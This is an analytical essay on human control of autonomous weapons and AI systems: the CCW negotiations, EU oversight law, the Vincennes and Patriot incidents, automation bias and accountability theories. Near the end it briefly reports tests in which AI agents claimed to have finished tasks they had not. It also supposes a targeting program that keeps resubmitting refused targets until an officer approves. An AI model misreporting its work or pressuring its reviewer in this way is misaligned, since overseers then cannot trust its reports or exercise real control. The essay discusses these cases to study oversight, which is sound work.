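In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), Aurel Sari thinks that the change in wording from "functionally integrated" to "operating together" matters. A military weather station that sends data to a missile battery is not "functionally integrated" with it, because the battery can fire without the data. But the two may be "operating together". In a modern network, one drone may detect a vehicle, a computer elsewhere may classify it, and a third machine may attack it. These machines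 may swap jobs from one hour to the next, so nobody can list the weapon's parts in advance.

The chair said that the new words meant the same thing and only avoided terms that delegations understood differently. Sari doubts this. He also points out that the definition depends on what a system is *capable* of, so a sensor that only might contribute to an autonomous attack could count as part of a weapon. States might then have to review the sensor as a weapon, and it is unclear whether they intended that. But a broad reading would help in assigning responsibility, because if the definition covered only the machine that fires, an army could move the decisive classification to a server and say that the weapon itself had selected nothing.

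### Whether the report created a new standard

Before the group adopted the report, Turkey stated its own interpretation of the text, according to an automatic United Nations transcript of the session. It said that the agreed elements create no new legal obligations and that the word "must" refers to duties each state already has. For Turkey, these do not include the duties in Additional Protocol I, which it has not joined. It did not accept that the passages using "must" reflect settled customary law. It added that the references to control and human judgment set no standard beyond existing humanitarian law and do not require constant, direct human control over a weapon.

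Much of this is uncontroversial. Panama, which wanted a stronger text, also said that the elements are not binding. The ICRC, which wants a treaty, said that control over effects follows from existing rules and is not a new requirement. The Lieber Institute published a similar assessment that the report does little more than repeat existing humanitarian law.

If the ICRC is right about the existing rules, they already require substantial human control, even if the report adds nothing to them. Turkey's statement would then mean only that the requirement comes from those rules rather than from the report. The two sides can agree that the report changed nothing and still disagree about what a commander has to do.

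The report may still have some value as legal evidence. Military powers including the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel joined a consensus that control and human judgment are necessary for complying with the law. A government that later claimed the law requires no human control would have to explain why it had agreed to this. Turkey's reservation about customary law weakens this evidence, at least against Turkey.

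Governments also disagreed about whether the listed measures were optional. Bangladesh complained that phrases such as "can limit" and "taking into account" could turn essential safeguards into options. The ICRC said all the measures were necessary, although their details would vary, and noted that none set a maximum area or duration. Canada replied that the measures depended on context and were not cumulative obligations. Canada's view makes sense for individual measures, since a weapon that attacks once within a minute hardly needs a separate deactivation system. But if an army may treat every measure as optional, the list gives its commanders no guidance.

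### The review conference of November 2026

The group recommended that the CCW's review conference endorse the elements and decide by consensus how the work should continue. The UN General Assembly had already called on the parties to complete the elements "with a view to future negotiations". In September, Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of moving to negotiations, including 70 of the convention's 128 parties (about 55%). Under the consensus rule, however, a few opponents can block that move.

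Austria wanted the conference to authorise negotiations on a protocol, and warned that another mandate for discussion would solve none of the outstanding issues. South Africa also asked for a clear negotiating mandate. Switzerland wanted a legally binding instrument, possibly combined with political commitments. Panama supported negotiations too, and suggested that the group meet for no more than five days if it was only going to repeat the discussions of the past ten years.

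Russia called human control important for complying with the law, but said that states should choose its forms and methods. It saw no convincing case for new restrictions or prohibitions, and argued that autonomous weapons could reduce harm. The United States was more supportive of further work. It proposed a mandate of several years, more sessions each year, subgroups on legal and technical questions, and voluntary exchanges about national practice. These measures could improve a future instrument, but they did not commit the United States to negotiating a binding one.

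The ICRC asked for more than the group had drafted. Its working paper on a binding instrument (ICRC, 2026) recommended prohibiting autonomous weapons designed or used to target humans directly, and limiting targets to objects that are military by nature. The ICRC's statement *Autonomous weapons* (2026), issued on 18 November during the conference, called on states to act immediately to preserve meaningful human control over the use of force. By the midpoint of the conference, 98 states supported a legally binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Human Rights Watch had counted 76 in September, but on a slightly different question, so the rise may overstate how many governments had changed their minds.

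The conference ended on 20 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes this to American and Russian opposition. Ziegler (2026) calls the result a minimal consensus in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*. The expert group will continue drafting through 2027 and 2028. The conference left the group to recommend whether the text should be legally binding, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026).

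The result is better for supporters of a treaty than a refusal to continue, because the group can still recommend a binding text. But the states that blocked a negotiating mandate can also block that recommendation. Supporters could instead write a treaty outside the CCW, as other governments did with anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. This would free them from the consensus rule, but the states with the most advanced autonomous weapons would probably not join. South Africa and India warned against splitting the work between forums. Either a separate treaty or a CCW protocol would bind only the states that accepted it, so the main advantage of staying in the CCW is the chance of persuading the major military powers to accept a protocol.

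### Human oversight outside conventional war

In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, who led the two largest military spenders, affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This is the clearest statement the two countries have made together about human control of weapons, but it is a political commitment, not a treaty. It does not mention the software that might warn a president of an incoming attack, even though a false warning could leave that president a few minutes to exercise control.

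The Council of Europe's convention on artificial intelligence, which opened for signature in 2024, binds the states that ratify it to adopt measures for adequate transparency and oversight, adapted to the context and the risks. It does not require a person to approve each decision. It also excludes national defence, so a family could not use it against an army over harm done by an autonomous munition.

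European data protection law comes closer to requiring a human decision. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects. The right has exceptions for contracts, consent and decisions that other laws authorise. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that an agency's automated credit score can itself be such a decision if a lender draws strongly on it. A company therefore cannot always avoid the rule by having an employee pass on what the computer recommended.

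Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, contains the most detailed duties. It applies to "high-risk" systems, including many that employers use to select staff or authorities use to control borders. Providers must design these systems so that people can effectively oversee them. Overseers must be able to understand a system's capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite contrary evidence. Article 26 requires organisations that use a high-risk system to assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

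These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them for many systems until as late as December 2027. Companies that breach them can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover (whichever is higher, for large companies). The Act exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes, so the EU regulates human oversight of software that sorts job applications in far more detail than human oversight of weapons.

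Even the AI Act mostly requires that people be *able* to intervene. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric features, it also requires at least two competent people to separately verify and confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum where it would be disproportionate.

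## Checking whether the human in the loop was in control

If a rule required a person to approve every attack, an army could comply by having an officer press "approve" on a screen every ten seconds. Her approvals would reveal little about whether she controlled the attacks. *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* gives the usual reasons why requiring an operator "in the kill chain" is too loose. Operators often have too little information and too little time, and the way a system presents information can bias them. After a harm, investigators therefore need a test of control that checks more than whether a person was involved.

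### Tracking and tracing

The best-known test comes from Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They extend Fischer and Ravizza's account of control so that the process that responds to a person's reasons can include a machine. They set two necessary conditions, tracking and tracing.

Tracking requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the relevant facts around it. The test is whether it would have behaved differently if those reasons or facts had been different. Correct answers are not enough to show tracking. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite an image classifier that told wolves from huskies without mistakes, but did so by detecting snow in the background, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf.

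Tracing requires at least one person among the designers and users who understands both what the system can do and that others may rightly hold her responsible for it. Suppose the programmers know a weapon's limits but assume that moral decisions are the commanders' business, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Tracing then fails because no single person understands both.

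The munition that hit the farm vehicle does badly on the tracking condition because it had no recall link, so it could not be called off even if news came that the enemy armour had left. Whether it meets the tracing condition depends on whether the commander understood how it would behave among farm traffic.

An unacceptable attack can still pass the test. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack may have full control of the weapon, which is why she is guilty. The test also does not specify whose reasons count or how reliably the system must respond to them. An army could pass too easily by counting only the reasons in its own mission orders.

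Kozlovski (2025) points out in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* that reasons do not always favour one option. If a commander has equally good reasons to attack either of two bridges, a targeting program that ranks one first is neither right nor wrong. Investigators therefore cannot tell whether a program tracked the commander's reasons just by asking whether it chose what the commander would have chosen.

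### Five checks

Investigators can turn these conditions into questions about a particular operator.

| Check | Evidence | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Time to decide | When the recommendation appeared and when she answered | She answered faster than anyone could examine the evidence |
| Information shown | A replay of her own screen | The decisive fact was missing or on another screen |
| Authority to refuse | Her orders, and what happened to people who refused | She had to justify refusals but not approvals |
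| Training | The exercises she took part in | The machine was always right in them |
| Record of refusals | Her refusals, compared with the machine's known errors | She refused far fewer recommendations than were wrong |

An organisation cannot pass these checks just by naming someone as responsible. As Kozlovski says of self-driving cars, arbitrarily designating the safety driver as responsible does not achieve tracing. The driver also needs suitable training and a system that makes it technically possible for her to act.

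In 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 quoted intelligence officers who said they had spent about 20 seconds checking each person whom a program called Lavender marked as a target in Gaza, mainly to confirm that the target was male. They said they knew the program was wrong in about 10% of cases. The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants and said analysts examined each target independently. Timestamps and the analysts' notes could help settle which account is right.

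We have to compare an operator's refusals with the number of false targets she probably saw. Suppose the munition had sent a picture of each target for approval, and an operator had approved all 200 she received. In the farming district, where about 36% of the munition's targets are farm vehicles, she would have approved roughly 72 attacks on them. Either she was not checking or the pictures were too poor to check. At the maker's error rate of 1%, we would expect only two errors in 200, with a 13% chance of none, so her record would prove very little. The army could learn more by including known false targets in exercises and counting how many she refused.

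### People who approved: USS Vincennes

When the cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, people identified the aircraft, recommended firing and gave the order. The ship's Aegis combat system tracked the airliner and displayed the data. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) used the ship's recordings to reconstruct what happened.

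| Time before the order to fire | What happened |
|---|---|
| 7 min 5 s | Radar detected the airliner 47 nautical miles away |
| About 4 min | An operator reported an F-14 fighter after a brief military identification signal, and the captain, Will Rogers, learned of a possible threat |
| About 3 min | The ship told headquarters that it meant to fire at 20 miles, and headquarters agreed but told it to warn the aircraft first |
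| About 2 min | The aircraft passed 20 miles, and Rogers held his fire |
| 20 to 30 s | A crew member began to report that the aircraft was descending |

The airliner was in fact climbing steadily along its assigned route when the missiles hit it at 13,500 feet. The military signal may have come from another aircraft on the ground at the airport. The operator had to move the identification device's search range by hand to follow the airliner, and the range may still have covered the runway.

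The sensors had collected accurate data. The officer who advised Rogers on air threats had a console that showed the altitude increasing, but he didn't look at it before passing on the reports of a descent. Rogers was watching the large screens, which could not show altitude in real time. He was also fighting Iranian gunboats, one of his guns had jammed, and a sharp turn was making the ship lean. General George Crist, who reviewed the investigation, estimated that Rogers had less than a minute to make the final decision.

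Rogers had the authority to refuse, and had used it two minutes earlier. Human control failed because he lacked adequate time and information, and to some extent because of inadequate training. An inexperienced officer had taken over one of the air-defence posts, which removed a second check on what Rogers heard.

Crist thought the false report of a descent "may have been pivotal". Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it unlikely that this report alone decided the outcome, since an aircraft at that height could still attack. Whether an aircraft is climbing away or diving towards a ship is one of the better clues to its pilot's intentions. If Crowe was right, the case that human approval protected the passengers is weaker, because a correct report would probably not have saved them. But David Carlson, who commanded the nearby frigate *Sides*, wrote in 1989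 that he had judged the same aircraft not to be a threat.

Crist issued a letter of censure to the officer who had failed to check the altitude. Crowe recommended withdrawing it, and the defence secretary agreed. Crowe concluded that there was no culpable conduct aboard and that Iran bore principal responsibility. He also said that Aegis had performed as designed, but recommended that its designers look at ways to put altitude trends on the large screens. The recommendation is consistent with the finding, because a machine can work as designed and still give its users too little help.

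### People who supervised: the Patriot batteries

Patriot is an American air-defence system that can fire with its crew only supervising. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18. The US Army counted three deaths in the two incidents. The software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile.

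The British accident summary said the Tornado's attackers had about one minute to decide, and that the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft if they had waited, because its flight path was changing. The Register (2004) quotes a British minister's report that blamed a fault in the system for identifying friendly aircraft. The report also described the troops as inexperienced, heavily reliant on technology and short of equipment that could have helped them recognise the Tornado.

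The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that the operating protocol was largely automatic and that the army had trained operators to trust the software. That approach suited heavy missile attacks, but in 30 days the batteries engaged only nine enemy missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

This ratio made it dangerous to trust the software's alarms, as with the farm vehicles. If the software had mistaken only one friendly sortie in 5,000 for a missile, it would have produced about eight false alarms, nearly as many as there were real missiles. A crew that believed every alarm would have been wrong almost half the time.

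Supervision can also fail because people misunderstand what their orders will do. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), the crews kept their launchers on standby after the loss of the Tornado. When a false missile track appeared on 2 April, an officer ordered the launchers to "ready" so that they could fire if necessary. The battery was still in automatic mode, and it fired.

The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more involvement and control, and changing the software, displays and training to make this possible. More human control would not have been enough on the *Vincennes*, where the crew believed one another rather than a machine that was accurate. Both that crew and the Patriot crews, who believed an inaccurate machine, needed an independent way to check what they were hearing or seeing, and the time to use it.

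### How readily people defer

Laboratory experiments show that this problem affects more than frightened crews. In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor gauges in a simulated cockpit, and gave some of them a computer that pointed out events. When the computer missed an event, the students using it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those without one. When it gave a wrong instruction that the gauges contradicted, about 65% followed it.

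Experts are better than novices at catching a machine's errors, but they still miss many. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience were right about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, accuracy fell to about 20% among the inexperienced radiologists and 45% among the most experienced.

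Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn (2024) asked about 9,000 adults in nine countries to judge whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. Participants could then change their answer after getting advice from either a human analyst or an AI system, depending on their group. People with the least knowledge of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most.

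The researchers measured what people already knew and did not assign them to training, so the finding does not show that a short training course is worse than none. People who knew a little about AI may have differed from the others in other ways. The participants were also members of the public, and no lives were at stake. The finding is stronger evidence against the assumption that some familiarity with AI makes people careful than it is in favor of any particular course.

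People seem to supervise software agents differently as they gain experience. Anthropic reported in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) that new users of its programming agent, Claude Code, let it run without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. They apparently stopped approving every step and watched for trouble instead. This may be a sensible use of attention, but the figures do not measure how many harmful actions either group missed. Programmers can also usually undo an agent's mistakes, which is not possible after an air strike.

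### Blaming the nearest person

Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, and the nearest operator of a badly designed automated system similarly absorbs the blame, which protects the system and those who built it. One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots suddenly had to fly by hand in confusing conditions, though years of automation had left them little practice at it. Public accounts focused on the pilots' errors.

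Press coverage of the *Vincennes* followed this pattern at first. Before the official report appeared, Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* said that blame had fallen on the operators and not on Aegis. But the Pentagon ended up censuring nobody on the ship, which shows that a case can end with nobody blamed as well as with the wrong person blamed.

Edmond Awad and colleagues (2020) asked people to assign blame for fatal accidents in cars with two drivers, one who steered and one who could take over. They varied which driver was human and which was a machine. When only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver more, whether human or machine. When a human and a machine shared the car and both made mistakes, participants blamed the machine less. The researchers worried that juries would therefore put too little pressure on manufacturers.

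This result does not show that the human deserved less blame. Participants may have thought that a person can be at fault in a way that software cannot, which is a reasonable view. But it would be a mistake to shift the blame that software cannot bear onto the driver, when some of it belongs to the people who designed the software. Not every blamed operator is a crumple zone. The safety driver in Tempe had a clear task and probably enough time to act, so her case is harder than the pilots'. Applying the five checks before assigning blame helps to separate these cases, because the checks show how much control each operator had.

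Ben Green (2022) makes a broader objection to oversight rules. He reviewed 41 policies that called for human oversight of government algorithms. He argued that people mostly cannot do the job the policies give them, and that the policies therefore make it easier for governments to adopt faulty systems. Suppose a ministry would reject software that wrongly refuses 5% of benefit claims, but accepts it once officials must review each refusal. If the officials catch 30% of the errors, the ministry still wrongly refuses 3.5% of claims.

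The drop from 5% to 3.5% counts in favour of oversight if the government would have used the software anyway, but Green argues that it might not have. He proposes that agencies should have to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that people can oversee it in the way planned, and get public approval before they start. This seems right, and the evidence can be simple. The ministry could give its officials 100 wrongful refusals mixed with correct ones and count how many of the wrongful ones they catch.

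### Control before launch

People can also exercise control before the machine starts. Peter Asaro and other critics of autonomous weapons want a person to decide on each attack shortly before it happens, but Mark Roorda thinks careful planning under NATO's targeting procedures is enough. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, who describe this dispute, agree with Roorda that control does not require someone to act close to the target in space or time.

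Limits on the target, area, duration and number of attacks can make mistaken attacks much less likely. Suppose the munition attacks 1% of the farm vehicles it meets, as in the earlier example, and 50 of them cross its search area each hour. If no tank appears, it meets 25 farm vehicles in 30 minutes and has a 22% chance of attacking one (1 − 0.99²⁵). If the commander cuts the search to six minutes, it meets five, and the chance falls to about 5%. The software is no more accurate, but it has fewer opportunities to make a mistake. A smaller area helps in the same way.

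A limit on the number of attacks helps with faults that every copy of the software shares. If the commander launches one munition and examines the result, someone may notice the tractor before the next launch.

Roorda's position is weaker on what commanders can know. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite former war crimes prosecutor Dan Saxon's list of what a general would have to consider before deploying an autonomous weapon. It includes the weapon's accuracy, the civilians nearby, the weapon's ability to comply with the law in that place, the chance of enemy tampering, the operators' training and whether anyone could switch the weapon off in time. A procedure can require the general to assess all this without ensuring that the general is able to.

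They also say that users should check beforehand whether a system will let them do what they ought to do. A pilot who discovers in flight that she cannot override her collision-avoidance system may be responsible for not finding this out before takeoff. Designers have to make such checks possible. If the munition's maker gave only one overall error rate, the commander could not have made a proper check from the manual, although she could have asked for more detail.

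Planning alone does not let operators respond to changes after the launch. Even the best plan would have failed when the farm vehicle drove in ten minutes later, unless someone was watching and could recall the munition. Limits set in advance are therefore a good substitute for approving each attack when the search is short and the area is predictable, but a poor one when a weapon searches for half an hour across land where people work.

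### Oversight set in advance for software agents

Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, apply a similar idea to software agents. Their example is an agent that answers a professor's email, handling dozens of messages an hour. If it handles 40 and she spends a minute on each, checking them takes two-thirds of her working day. If she looks only at weekly totals, she may find out too late that it has sent a confidential manuscript to six people. They argue as follows:

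1. Reviewing every action defeats the purpose of an agent, and reviewing only overall patterns is too coarse to prevent some harms.
2. So its user should also set a "normative agenda" in advance: its purposes, the limits of its authority, the considerations it should weigh, and the conditions under which it must ask her.
3. She should then inspect what it did and revise the agenda.
4. Doing this properly is how she fulfils her duty to guard against harm.
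5. If harm of that kind happens anyway, she must still answer for it, because she had an earlier opportunity to take precautions. She need not be to blame.

The agenda matters because each step can look reasonable even when the overall result is bad. The agent might decline one student's meeting because the slot is taken and another's because the request came late. Over a week, it could turn away mostly students without any single refusal alerting the professor, who considers supervising them one of her main duties.

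Premise 1 is stronger than it needs to be, since she could approve only the few messages that would be hard to take back. Baum and colleagues allow for this by letting the agenda specify when the agent must stop and ask. The more serious assumption is that the agent will follow the agenda and leave a truthful record. They cite tests of live agents by Shapira and colleagues that found eleven kinds of failure, including agents that reported finishing tasks they had not finished, which would mislead a user who relied on those reports. Baum and colleagues accept the consequence that if nobody can oversee a high-risk agent properly, nobody should deploy it yet.

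The cycle of inspection and revision is also suitable only when early mistakes are tolerable. The professor can apologise to the students and change the agenda, but an army that improved its munition by learning about farm vehicles in the same way would kill six people with each mistake. It would therefore have to do most of its learning in simulations and on test ranges.

Premise 5 fits the view that the commander owes the families an explanation even if she did nothing wrong. It is less helpful when many people share the work, as engineers, buyers, commanders and operators do in an army, because Baum and colleagues limit their account to one person supervising one or more agents. They also admit that written agendas and inspection records can create an illusion of control. They cite work by Faas and colleagues on how a human in the loop can make decisions look legitimate even when that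 person did not really control them, which supports Green. An investigator can ask for the last few revisions of the agenda and what prompted them. If nobody has changed it after months of use, probably nobody has been reading the logs.

### Whether someone can always be accountable

Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, argue that in some groups of people and machines, no way of assigning responsibility to individuals can work. They set four requirements:

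- Only those who causally contributed to an outcome bear responsibility for it.
- Nobody's share may exceed the probability with which they could foresee the outcome.
- At least one share must be large enough to matter.
- The shares must add up to one.

They measure a machine's autonomy by multiplying two numbers between 0 and 1: how often it acts outside what people would approve, and how much of its beliefs its supervisor cannot infer. They argue that in a feedback loop of *n* people and machines, where the least autonomous machine scores Λ, nobody can foresee certain outcomes with a probability above 1 − Λ. The shares can then add up to at most *n*(1 − Λ). If this is less than one, which happens when Λ is greater than 1 − 1/*n*, the requirements contradict each other.

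For a loop of three, the threshold is about 0.67. In the paper's example of a trading firm, Λ is 0.621, so the shares can add up to 3 × 0.379, or about 1.14, which is enough to cover all the responsibility. If Λ rises to 0.70, they can add up to only 0.90, and a tenth of the responsibility can't be assigned to anyone. Better audits would not help unless they also made the machines less autonomous. According to the paper, responsibility can always be assigned when there is no feedback loop.

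The limit on foresight is the weakest requirement, because we blame people for taking risks, and even a small risk can be inexcusable. Suppose a man loads one bullet into a six-chambered revolver, spins the cylinder, fires at someone and kills him. He could foresee the death with a probability of one in six, so he can bear at most a sixth of the responsibility. Nobody else did anything, so the other five-sixths belongs to nobody, even though no autonomous machine was involved. Similarly, if the munition has an error rate of 1%, the commander, the operator, the engineer and the munition can together bear at most 4% of the responsibility. The requirements therefore conflict even in simple cases where the paper says they do not. This suggests that the limit on foresight causes the conflict, not autonomous machines.

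The claim that nobody can foresee more than 1 − Λ does not hold in general either. It confuses not knowing what a machine is thinking with not knowing what will happen. A supervisor may not know why a trading program does what it does, but know that it loses money on nine days out of ten. She can foresee a loss with 90% probability, however high the program's autonomy. Matthias made a similar mistake when he dismissed statistical predictions about lifts.

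Baum and colleagues would reject the requirement that shares add up to one. They hold that a user and a manufacturer can each be fully answerable for the same harm, and that a bigger share for one does not leave less for the other. Tibebu and Shemtaga reply to a milder objection by showing that a lower required total only moves the threshold, but this does not answer someone who denies that there is a total. The requirement that shares add up to one suits money better than blame, because a court that awards $6 million has to decide who pays it.

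The theorem is also limited by definition to outcomes that nobody outside the loop affects. It therefore does not apply when someone outside made a difference, such as the director who could have capped the trading firm's daily losses or the general who decided where to use a weapon. Machines inside the loop, however, can receive shares of responsibility. In a loop of one doctor and two programs with equal foresight, the formula assigns two-thirds of the responsibility to software that cannot apologise, pay compensation or explain itself to a patient's family. The experiments on 3,000 randomly generated systems do not address these objections, because they check the calculations against the model without testing whether the model matches real organisations.

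Their advice on feedback loops is useful even without the theorem. They suggest that an AI system should not observe a reviewer's responses and adapt to them during the same decision. Suppose an officer refuses a target, and the targeting program keeps resubmitting it with different pictures and higher scores until she agrees. The log would show her final approval, so she would appear to have been in control. An investigator who counts refusals should therefore also count how many of the refused targets were resubmitted.
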